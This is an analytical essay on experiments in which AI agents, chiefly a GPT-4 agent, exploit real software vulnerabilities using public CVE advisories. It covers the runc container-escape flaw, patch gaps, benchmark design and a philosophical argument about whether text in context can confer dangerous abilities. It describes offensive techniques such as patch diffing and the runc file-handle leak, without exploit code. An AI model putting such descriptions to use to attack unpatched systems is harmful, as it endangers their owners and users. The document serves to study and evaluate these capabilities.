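# AI agents exploiting software flaws from public advisories as evidence that new information can unlock a dangerous capability

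## Vulnerabilities, advisories and AI agents

Software maintainers publish descriptions of security flaws so that users know to install a fix, but attackers can read them too. Since 2024, several research groups have given these descriptions to AI agents, which are language models that can operate a computer, and measured how many more flaws the agents could exploit with the descriptions than without them. The results bear on a dispute in AI safety about whether a system can gain a dangerous new ability after its training has finished. Some people hold that it can't, because it no longer learns. If a paragraph of public text can enable a previously harmless agent to carry out attacks, that view is wrong for at least some abilities.

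A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not permit. Most publicly known vulnerabilities are listed in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a number and a short description. An advisory is any public text that announces a vulnerability, such as a CVE description or a vendor's notice.

### One flaw from discovery to fix

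CERT/CC is a centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities. Its guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, divides the life of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the program runc, went through all six. Runc starts containers on Linux machines. A container isolates a program from the machine it runs on, and this flaw let the program escape. The dates up to publication come from *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024), and the later ones come from the CVE record, as republished by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2024).

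| Date | Event | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 20 November 2023 | Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk finds the flaw and starts building test exploits to confirm it | Nothing |
| 11–12 December | Snyk reports it to Docker, which decides that it belongs to runc's maintainers | Nothing |
| 2 January 2024 | GitHub assigns the CVE number | At most a number with no detail |
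| 17 January | The maintainers send patches to their security mailing list, under embargo until 31 January | Nothing more |
| 31 January | The maintainers release runc 1.1.12; Docker, Amazon, Google and Ubuntu ship updates the same day | The description, the advisory and the patch itself |
| By 19 April | The US cybersecurity agency CISA marks the flaw as having a proof of concept | Outside analyses and test code |
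| Up to March 2025 | Red Hat is still issuing repaired packages for some of its products | All of the above |

Few people knew about the flaw for about ten weeks. Its CVE number was reserved early, but CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* explains that a reserved number is only a placeholder until someone publishes the record. The embargo gave companies that ship runc two weeks to prepare updates before attackers could learn about the flaw.

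Then nearly all the details were published on one day. The CVE description runs to about 120 words. It gives the affected versions (1.1.11 and earlier), the cause (runc leaves open an internal handle to a file on the host machine), the consequence (a container can reach the host's files) and the version that fixes the flaw. This is close to the minimum that the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) now require: a product, a type or cause, a prose summary and at least one public reference other than the record itself. SC Media describes CVE entries as pointers to fuller material elsewhere that contain no step-by-step instructions for exploiting or fixing anything.

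The fuller material can be much more helpful. The runc record links to the maintainers' advisory, the exact change in the source code and later write-ups by outsiders. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, the maintainers' notice to the public mailing list, explained the mechanism at length, and another developer replied with thanks for the detail. So "the agent had the advisory" can mean that it had only 120 words, or that it also had all the linked material.

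Advisories are published so that users know to patch. Sarai's notice shows why this matters, since users had no general workaround short of running only trusted containers and giving up one of runc's commands. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledged years ago that any public discussion of vulnerabilities may help a hacker, but held that the benefits outweigh the risk.

### Why old flaws stay usable

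A published fix protects only the machines that have installed it. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given machine, and during that time an attacker has the description, and often the repaired code, while the machine still runs the broken version. The repaired code is informative in itself. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, describe "patch diffing", in which an attacker compares the software before and after the fix to see what changed, and works back from there to the flaw. ("N-day" is another name for a vulnerability that is already public.)

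Even well-run software leaves a gap between a fix becoming public and users installing it. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined, the fix appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that carried it to users. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

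Most organisations are slower than that. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) looked at flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, which ought to be fixed first. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the figures cover about 13,000 organisations, and Verizon attributes the decline to the number of new flaws. Exploiting vulnerabilities has also become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

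Some machines are hardly ever patched. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, whose owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for firmware that only the vendor can supply. Shared components add another delay. Every product that contains runc needs its own repaired package, so Red Hat was still producing them more than a year later. *'Leaky Vessels' Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024) puts the share of cloud environments with the runc flaw at 60%. That figure comes from a security vendor, Orca, and is hard to rely on without knowing more about its customers, but it suggests how widely a single component can spread.

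### Proof of concept, exploit, and what the agent is told

Knowing that a flaw exists is not enough to use it. A proof of concept is an input that shows the vulnerability is real, often by making the program crash. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to cause real harm, such as running unauthorised code. Practitioners blur the two (the term "POC exploits" appears in Snyk's own timeline), but the meaning of a test result depends on which one the test involves.

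Automated tests of agents judge a submission by running it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, requires a proof of concept. It runs the agent's input on the program before and after the fix, and counts a success only if the unfixed version crashes and the fixed one does not. The second run rules out crashes caused by other bugs. Even reproducing a known flaw from public reports takes human experts about five hours, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite.

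Xiao and colleagues used a stricter test for a Firefox exploit. The agent's code had to read a random secret from a file that the browser's JavaScript engine should never be able to reach, and it had to work on the unpatched version but fail on the patched one. A crash alone did not count. For web applications, a crash is often irrelevant. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CVE-Bench, a benchmark that accepts any of eight harmful outcomes, including an unauthorised administrator login and the theft of data from a database.

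Tests also vary in how much the agent knows at the start. In a zero-day setting, the testers tell the agent nothing about the vulnerability, so it has to find the flaw before it can use it. In a one-day setting, they give it published information about the flaw. The names come from security practice, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. In a zero-day test, the flaw is usually an old one that the testers know about but do not disclose to the agent.

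Benchmarks define "one-day" differently. CyberGym has four levels of help: the code alone, then a text description, then a trace showing where the program crashed, then the patch. Wang and colleagues use "one-day" only for the last level. In CVE-Bench, according to Yan, a one-day test supplies only a high-level description. Two one-day scores may therefore come from agents that were given very different amounts of information.

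### What an agent does with a document

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights. The text the procedure takes as input is called the context. A model with weights θ and context c assigns each possible next piece of text x a probability P(x | c, θ). A program picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to c, and runs the procedure again.

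An agent is such a model in a loop with tools:

1. The model reads its context, which begins with the instructions.
2. It writes a request to use a tool, for example a command for the terminal.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes its next request, until it finishes or reaches a limit.

The software around the model can be very simple. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent from GPT-4, a detailed prompt and a standard loop called ReAct, in 91 lines of code. Its tools were a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. An average attempt used 347,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,700 of output. The input was large because the tools returned whole web pages and terminal logs. The agent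 needed about 11 actions per attempt on the runc flaw. One successful attack on a WordPress plugin took 100 actions, 70 of them to navigate the website.

Putting an advisory into the context changes c but not θ. The model's next request can now depend on the fact that runc 1.1.11 leaks a file handle, so the model can go straight to that part of the program instead of searching for the flaw. Its existing abilities, such as writing code and interpreting error messages, stay the same. The effect ends with the run, because the context is gone and the next run starts from the same weights. It can end sooner if the software trims the context to save space. Yan describes one agent that kept only its first instructions and its last three exchanges with the terminal. Continual learning, by contrast, would be a lasting improvement from experience after training. But an operator can reproduce the effect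 just by supplying the document again, to as many copies of the model as they want to run.

The runc flaw makes it unusually easy to separate what GPT-4 learned in training from what it learned from the description it was given. Fang and colleagues give 6 November 2023 as the end of GPT-4's training data. McNamara found the flaw about two weeks later and the maintainers announced it at the end of January, so no text about it can have shaped the weights. The agent still exploited it when given the description. However, Sarai's notice compares the flaw with a runc escape from 2019, which had been discussed publicly for years before the cutoff, and GPT-4 may well have learned the general idea of such attacks from material like that.

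### Five attempts or one

The same agent can fail at a task on one attempt and solve it on another, because the program draws each piece of text according to a set of probabilities. Researchers therefore report two figures. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. Pass at 5 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in five attempts.

An agent's success rate per attempt can differ widely from its pass at 5, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts. Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts when it had the descriptions. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the chance of failing all five attempts at a task would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the agent would solve about 92% of tasks at least once. It solved 13 of 15, which is within one task of that estimate. Tasks are rarely equally hard, though, and uneven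 difficulty lowers pass at 5. An agent that always solved six of the 15 tasks and never solved the other nine would also succeed in 40% of its attempts, but its pass at 5 would be only 40%.

Pass at 5 is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep retrying on an unmonitored machine. If the first failure will trigger an alarm, the success rate on a single attempt matters instead.

Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of their 15 vulnerabilities within five attempts when it had the public descriptions in its context, and 7% when it didn't. The same model did far better with information that was available to anyone.

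## The argument that information can suffice

The gap between GPT-4's two scores is awkward for anyone who accepts the following argument:

1. A released model does not learn anything lasting, because its weights no longer change.
2. Text in its context can give it facts but not skills.
3. A dangerous new ability requires a new skill.
4. Therefore a released model cannot gain a dangerous new ability.

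If the first three statements are true, so is the conclusion. Several researchers and commentators have defended the claims about lasting learning and about skills. The claim that danger requires new skills gets much less attention, and it is the one the advisory experiments contradict.

### What the sceptics have written

There is little disagreement that current AI models lack lasting learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models "learn essentially nothing". If the world changes, human experts have to collect new data and build a new model. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores current models near 0% for long-term memory storage and treats long contexts and search tools as workarounds. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche compares the models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a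 conversation and even learn during it, but have lost everything by the next day.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, offers one qualification. It lists in-context learning and memory features, both already in wide use, among the ways a system's behaviour can change after deployment. A memory feature typically saves notes from one session and puts them in the context of later ones, so the product people use may keep changing while the model's weights stay fixed. Still, the reply to the sceptical argument does not depend on models learning anything lasting, since an operator can supply the same document every time.

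Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, defended the claim about skills in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and draft essays with him, and he rated them five out of ten. Unlike a human editor, the models did not get better with practice, and rewriting their instructions helped little, so he felt stuck with "the abilities you get out of the box". He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, a method that would not teach any child to play, however good the notes.

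Patel was writing about jobs and timelines, not danger. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped, and he gave even odds that models would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI companies were training models to use browsers and Excel before release, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn those skills on the job. He told Dwarkesh Podcast readers to expect gradual progress and said human-level continual learning was perhaps another five to ten years away. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

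Patel did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's next suggestions were good, though the improvement disappeared when the session ended. He also expected written summaries of experience to work badly outside software engineering, which he called very text-based. Exploiting a software flaw is also highly text-based, so his essay gives little reason to doubt that an agent could do it from a written description. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied under the essay, doubted that models' inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. He thought the models of the time fell short at programming because they got confused or managed long tasks badly.

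The researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a different doubt in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion under it. Suppose developers removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, and a reader who does not understand matrix multiplication cannot understand eigenvectors.

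His explanation is that a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, so only a limited number of steps can build on one another before it has to write something down. It then starts again with the same weights, and the textbook is as unintelligible as before. A human student would understand a little more every week because her brain changes as she reads.

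One commenter objected that the model could write out a partial insight in plain words, read it back, and build on it in the next pass. Byrnes answered that such notes would just be more textbook material. The commenter still thought that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach a model to write explanations it could use itself. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. The disagreement is partly about how far future models will improve.

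Neither Patel nor Byrnes uses these limits to argue that today's models cannot become more dangerous. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* comes closest, in its discussion of developers who remove hazardous material from training data. A deployed model can still look up the material, but the essay argues that it can process and combine only a limited amount of it in context. Continual learning would remove that limit and make the filtering much less useful. This claim is about how much material a model can use, and is more careful than saying outright that text cannot supply skills. But it does mean that the safety benefit of filtering depends on how much a model can do with a document it has never seen.

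### The reply

Fang and colleagues did not retrain GPT-4, so their agent gained the ability to attack a dozen more pieces of software from text alone.

The sceptic's argument fails whether the advisory gave the agent facts or a skill, so the reply does not depend on exactly where facts end and skills begin. If the advisory supplied only facts, then the agent gained a dangerous ability without needing a new skill. If it supplied a skill, then text in the context can supply skills. The agent could already write code and use a terminal, so it is more natural to say that it gained facts.

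One case is enough to refute a universal premise, but it refutes only that premise. Byrnes could accept the experiment without changing his mind about linear algebra. In the discussion under his essay, he argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new, because he doesn't count combining familiar ideas in a new way as learning. The runc attack fits that account, since GPT-4 had probably already learned the general idea and the description indicated where to apply it. The experiment also doesn't count against Patel's saxophone example, because it didn't test skills that take physical practice.

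Released models may not acquire deep new skills, but the result undermines the inference that they therefore cannot become more dangerous.

### Three readings of the claim

"Information can suffice" is ambiguous, and its readings differ a lot in how much evidence they need.

The strongest version of the argument, that the right text would give any system the ability to exploit a flaw, is false. A spell checker cannot attack anything, whatever document it is given. Among language models, a single one that has the description of a flaw and still fails to exploit it is enough to refute the claim.

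A more plausible reading is that information suffices for a model with enough background skill, meaning what it can already do without the information. But if researchers judge whether a model had enough skill by whether it succeeded, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. They need a separate measure of skill, such as the model's score on programming tasks unrelated to the flaw. They can then check whether models above some score succeed with the advisory while models below it fail. A clear threshold would make the claim useful for forecasting, but the claim would be much weaker if success depended on the details of each flaw.

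The most modest reading is that, for at least one task, a given agent succeeds with a text and fails without it. Researchers can establish this with a comparison that changes only the text, provided they make enough attempts to rule out luck. The reply to the sceptic requires no more than this. Policymakers would also need to know how often information makes the difference and for which other dangers, and this reading covers neither.

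### Information as one part of a cause

The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains why it is confusing to ask whether the description or the model was responsible for the exploits. In his example, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down too. The experts mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, and that no other sufficient set was present that day.

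Mackie calls this an inus condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. More formally, A is an inus condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

In the advisory experiments, P is a working exploit for a particular flaw and A is the description of that flaw. X is everything else needed to get from the description to the exploit: a capable model, its tools, an unpatched target and enough attempts. Y covers all other routes to the exploit, such as an agent finding the flaw by itself. Different experiments bear on different parts of the definition.

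| Part of the condition | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The description is insufficient | A weaker model, or the same model without a terminal, fails with the same text | Every model succeeds with the text |
| The description is a necessary part | The same agent fails at the same flaw without the text | The agent succeeds just as often without it |
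| The whole combination is unnecessary | Another agent finds the flaw unaided, or works from the patch | No other route ever works |
| The whole combination is sufficient | The skilled agent with the description succeeds nearly every time | It often fails with everything in place |

Fang and colleagues' comparison with and without descriptions mostly tests whether the description was a necessary part. It matches a simpler test from Mackie's later work. As *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises it, a cause is necessary in the circumstances if the effect would not have happened without it. The agent exploited 13 flaws with a description and only one without, so the description seems to have been necessary in this sense for at least 12 of the 13. If the agent would have found the remaining flaw anyway, that success had two sufficient causes, and the simpler test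 gives the wrong answer in such cases. The notes list this problem, known as overdetermination, among the difficulties for Mackie's account.

Even here, the CVE description may have been necessary only in a limited sense. Mackie points out that part of a sufficient condition can be replaceable even if the other parts are not enough without it, because something else might take its place. A copy of the patch or a blog post about the flaw might have served the agent as well as the CVE description did. The experiment therefore supports a claim about having *some* suitable information, not about CVE entries in particular.

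The sufficiency condition fits less well, because most of the agent's attempts failed even with the descriptions. The description, the model and the tools together did not guarantee an exploit, and Mackie's definition does not allow for chance. The definition could still apply if the program's random choices were counted as part of X, but nobody can observe in advance whether those choices will be favourable. It is more practical to give up strict sufficiency and say that the description greatly raised the probability of success.

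Mackie's account also allows both the description and the model to be credited, each in a different comparison. He calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. The question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete, he says, because it doesn't specify the field. Someone may be asking what separates people who get influenza from people who do not, or why only some people fall ill when the virus is present in all of them. The description separates success from failure among GPT-4's attempts on these 15 flaws, while the model does so among attempts by various models that all have the description. The first comparison is relevant to a security company that wants to know what its next advisory will enable, and the second to a developer deciding whether to release a stronger model.

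### Facts, skills and three examples

The premise that text supplies facts but not skills relies on an old distinction between declarative knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), argued that knowing how is not just knowing more facts. He imagined a good chess player who gives a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The poor player may memorise them all and still play badly, because he cannot tell when each one applies. A further maxim about when to apply the others would raise the same problem, so at some point the player has to be able to use what he has heard.

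This is a good argument against the idea that information suffices on its own, but a much weaker one against the idea that it suffices for a system with enough background skill, because Ryle's good player could make excellent use of a new maxim.

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson described how people turn facts into skills. A beginner holds facts about the task in memory and uses general-purpose procedures to interpret them step by step, which is slow and error-prone. With practice, the beginner "compiles" the facts into procedures specific to the task and no longer has to consult them. But the beginner can often do the task, clumsily, before compiling any of the facts.

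That description fits an agent with an advisory fairly well, though Anderson's theory is about people. The agent reads the facts and applies general skills to them. It never compiles the facts into new skills, so it has to read them again on every run. Patel can therefore be right that models do not improve with practice, even though an agent can carry out an attack using a text it has just read.

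Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's conclusion. In *Knowing How* (2001), they argue that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. Knowing how would then be a kind of knowing that, and it would be harder to say why text could never convey it. However, they add that the person must grasp the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do and not just as something described. A sceptic can still object that text conveys the fact without this practical grasp. The dispute does not settle what an agent can do with an advisory, so ordinary examples are more helpful.

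Text can convey a new procedure to a reader who already has the skills each step requires. A recipe, for example, lets a competent cook make a dish she has never made, on the first try, by listing steps she can already carry out in an order she did not know. Someone who has never cooked may get stuck at "fold in the egg whites".

A CVE description is closer to a map than to a recipe. A map shows where things are and leaves the traveller to work out a route. She might still reach the place without it by wandering around, so the map mostly saves her the search. Similarly, a CVE description identifies the flaw and leaves the agent to work out the attack. A published proof of concept is more like a recipe because it gives the steps.

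The sceptic's premise works best for skills like riding a bicycle or playing the saxophone, which is Patel's example. A beginner cyclist can learn from a book that she should steer in the direction she is falling, but she will still fall over. She needs feedback and practice, and her nervous system has to change.

The examples suggest that whether a text helps depends on whether the reader already has the skills it requires. This condition is easier to meet for software attacks, because an agent acts by writing. If it can work out the right command, it can also carry it out, whereas a cyclist may know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it. Some exploits may still depend on a feel for how a program behaves that no description conveys.

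Byrnes's textbook does not fit any of the examples neatly, because it is full of declarative knowledge, yet he predicts that a model could not use it. His worry is about unfamiliar *concepts*, which facts can involve as easily as skills can. Defenders of the claim that context has limits would do better to draw the line where he does, between rearranging known concepts and acquiring new ones. The advisory result cannot show whether a model can acquire new concepts from text, because the descriptions used concepts that GPT-4 probably had. Answering that question would require experiments on learning from text.

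### Ability now and ability if told

The sceptic could still deny that any *new* ability appeared. On this view, GPT-4 could exploit the runc flaw all along and merely lacked a piece of information. Ordinary language allows this. If a woman has a working phone but not her cousin's number, she can call him in one sense and can't in another.

Let s(θ, c) be the probability that an agent with weights θ and context c succeeds at a task. Its ability now is s(θ, c₀), where c₀ is the text it currently has. Its ability if told is the highest value of s(θ, c) across all texts c in some set C that a person might give it.

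The argument then depends on which texts C contains. C is more useful if it contains only texts that exist and excludes those with the complete answer. It then grows whenever someone publishes an advisory, so the agent's ability if told can rise while its weights stay the same. If C contained every possible text, training would fix the agent's ability if told, and the sceptic would be right that nothing new can appear later. But C would then include a finished exploit with an instruction to copy it, and an agent that can copy text is not necessarily a skilled attacker.

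The sceptic can therefore keep the conclusion only by reinterpreting it to mean that a released model will never do more than it could already have done if someone had given it the right information. That may be true, but it is not reassuring, because nobody has measured what the model could do with texts that do not exist yet. An evaluator who tested GPT-4 on runc in December 2023 could not have supplied the description of the flaw that the maintainers published at the end of January. A failed attempt, though an accurate measure of the model's ability at the time, would have been a poor guide to what it could do eight weeks later.

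Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related complaint about assessments that treat AI systems as unchanging. They are concerned with systems that adapt after release, but the problem also arises for a model with fixed weights, because the texts available to it keep changing. Evaluators who want to estimate what such a model could do if given the relevant information have to choose which documents to provide and whether to let it search for more, and those choices can change the score a great deal.

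## The 2024 GPT-4 experiment and the dispute over what its agent could read

The agent that exploited 13 of 15 flaws could also search the web, so its score reflects both the descriptions it was given and whatever it used them to find. Ten days after the paper appeared, a critic argued that the agent's finds included finished exploits. The experiment leaves little doubt that text made the difference between failure and success, but how much skill GPT-4 added is much less certain.

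### The fifteen flaws

Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, released their paper on 11 April 2024. Most earlier tests of hacking agents had used toy exercises, so Fang and colleagues collected flaws in real software, 14 from CVE records and one from a 2017 academic paper about attacks that exploit the timing of database operations. Hackers had used a form of that attack to do $50 million of damage to a cryptocurrency exchange.

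| Type of flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in the browsers of a website's other users | 5 |
| Remote code execution | Run code on someone else's machine | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend | 2 |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a website's database queries | 1 |
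| Key leakage | Read a secret key that the software exposes | 1 |
| Container escape | Reach the host machine from inside a container | 1 |
| Database timing attack | Send simultaneous orders to spend the same money twice | 1 |

All 15 flaws are in open-source software, because the team had to run the vulnerable versions itself. It dropped any flaw it could not reproduce because of missing dependencies, broken containers or a CVE description that was too vague. Dropping flaws with vague descriptions favours the agent, since the remaining descriptions are more helpful than usual. The 87% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how the agent would do on the CVE catalogue as a whole. Two of the cross-site scripting flaws share a CVE number, so the sample is slightly smaller than it looks.

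Eight of the 15 vulnerabilities are rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended, according to the dates of their CVE records. Those dates are a slightly imperfect guide to what GPT-4 could have seen, because a fix can appear in public source code before the record does. Two of the 11 have CVE numbers from 2023, although their records came out in 2024.

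The researchers gave the agent 1,056 tokens of instructions, which included being creative, trying different approaches and not giving up. The agent could retrieve the CVE description of its target flaw. The database timing attack has no CVE record, and the team's diagram of the agent shows an instruction that simply names the attack. The researchers judged by hand whether each attempt had worked.

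### Scores, steps and cost

When given descriptions of the flaws, the agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, or about 30 of 75, with five attempts at each of the 15 flaws. Across the 13 flaws it could exploit, it still failed more than half the time.

The GPT-4 agent exploited all four of the flaws that became public before the model's training cutoff and nine of the 11 (82%) that became public after it. These numbers are too small for the difference to be evidence that GPT-4 was remembering the older flaws. The two flaws it never exploited were a cross-site scripting flaw in a web platform whose menus the agent could not operate and a remote code execution flaw with a detailed description in Chinese. The team thought the Chinese description might have confused the agent, which was working from English instructions.

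GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws when given the same descriptions. Fang and colleagues thought that these models were much worse at using tools. They suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", one that appears in a stronger model with little sign of it in weaker ones, but said this needed more research. According to ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, they had no access to GPT-4's commercial rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models that failed were therefore all clearly weaker than GPT-4, so the results don't show how sharp the threshold is.

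Two widely used vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero. This comparison is less informative because the team could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and they do not exploit flaws autonomously.

The agent took an average of 24.3 actions per attempt with the description and 21.3 without it, even though it then had to find the flaw first. Fang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's limited context length was part of the reason. They also saw that without a description the agent typically picked one type of attack and tried variations of it, rather than going back to try another type. This crude way of searching partly explains its low score without descriptions, and a better-organised agent with the same model might do better.

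An average attempt cost $3.52, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Half an hour looks optimistic, because setting up the software and reproducing the exploit took Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) between 5 and 24 hours for each of the 40 web flaws in their benchmark, *CVE-Bench*. Either a human would usually cost far more than $25, or the 2024 flaws were unusually easy.

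Without the description, the agent exploited one flaw, so between one and five of its 75 attempts succeeded. If each attempt cost about as much as an attempt with the description, each successful exploit would have cost roughly $53 to $264, at least six times as much as with the description.

### Thirteen flaws against one

The 13-fold gap depends heavily on a single success. If the agent had exploited two flaws instead of one when it wasn't given the descriptions, the gap would have been 6.5-fold.

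Comparing the results flaw by flaw is more reliable. If the one flaw the agent exploited without a description was among the 13 it exploited with one, then 12 flaws went from failure to success when the agent got the description, and none went the other way. If the description made no difference, each of those 12 would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 favouring the description would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096, which makes luck an implausible explanation.

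The size of the effect is much less certain. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 98% for the score with descriptions, and from about 0.2% to 32% for the score without. If the true scores were 60% and 32%, the description would have less than doubled the score. The intervals also treat the 15 flaws as a random sample, which they were not.

The 7% may also understate what an attacker could achieve without a description. Fang and colleagues checked whether the agent exploited the particular flaw on their list, but an agent that doesn't know which flaw to attack may find a different one. In *CVE-Bench*, which accepts any successful attack, Zhu and colleagues found that one agent did better within five attempts without a description, because it found easier flaws than the one the description covered.

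Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the two scores. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* warned that hackers could now automate attacks as soon as a flaw became public. ITPro emphasised the 7% score and described the need for a CVE description as a limit on GPT-4's offensive potential, but that limit is weak because the descriptions are public. Dark Reading wrongly reported that the agent had only the advisories to go on, and did not mention its web search.

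### Finding the flaw and exploiting it

The description could have helped the agent by identifying the flaw or by explaining how to attack it. Fang and colleagues reported one clue about which mattered more. Without a description, the agent correctly identified five of the 15 flaws (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five.

The agent exploited 12 flaws only when it had a description. Without one, it identified at most four of them and never found the other eight or more. Failure to find the flaw therefore accounts for at least two thirds of the gap between its results with and without descriptions, whatever else the descriptions contributed.

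The four remaining cases are harder to interpret. Suppose that the description did nothing except identify the flaw. Then an agent that had identified a flaw unaided should have been just as good at exploiting it as one that had read about it. The expected number of exploits without descriptions would be:

15 × 0.33 × 0.87 ≈ 4

The agent managed only one. At first sight, then, the description must also have helped with the attack.

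However, the 87% is the agent's success rate over five attempts that all started with the description. Without it, the agent had to identify the flaw anew in every attempt. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, identifying a third of them within five attempts would mean a chance of about 8% of identifying a given flaw in each attempt. The agent would then have identified each flaw it found at all in only about 1.2 of the five attempts on average. It would thus have had roughly one try at exploiting each of the five flaws it identified, with a 40% chance of success.

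The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that tries are independent and that the description helps only with identification.

| Attempts in which the agent identifies each of the five flaws | Chance of exploiting each flaw | Expected exploits | Chance of one exploit or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 40% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 2 of 5 | 64% | 3.2 | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 87% | 4.3 | 0.1% |

A single exploit is unsurprising if the agent got one try at each flaw, but would be very strong evidence that the description also helped with the attack if it got five. The true number is closer to one, but the paper has no figures for how many attempts identified each flaw, and the agent may have found the easy ones repeatedly. An agent that has used half its context on searching also has less left for the attack.

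It is also unclear what counted as identifying a flaw. If naming the right type of attack was enough, the agent may still not have known which page or input to target, and a description often includes that information.

Another of the identification figures is inconsistent. Fang and colleagues wrote that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws that became public after the cutoff, but there were 11 of these, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Six would be 54.5%, and the agent identified only five flaws in total. The researchers may have mistakenly divided by nine, the number of later flaws the agent exploited with a description, since five out of nine is 55.6%. In that case, all five flaws it identified became public after the cutoff. That would be mildly reassuring, because GPT-4 couldn't have read about any of them in training.

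A sample of 15 flaws is large enough to show that the descriptions had an effect and that much of it came from identifying the flaw, but too small to show whether they also helped with the attack. To test that, researchers would need to give the agent only the type and location of each flaw, then compare the results with those from the full description.

### Rohlf's objection

All of this assumes that the CVE description was the text that enabled the agent's exploits. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (21 April 2024), Chris Rohlf, who writes about software security, argued that it probably wasn't. Two months earlier, he had criticised the same group's work on hacking websites in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*.

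Rohlf searched for public exploits and found them for 11 of the flaws. Each flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue built on CVE records, linked to the exploit, and that entry was often the first result on Google. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. Since the agent could search the web, it could have found them too. He concluded that the experiment had shown GPT-4 could find and combine existing content and code, which is useful for automation, but had not shown that it could write an exploit.

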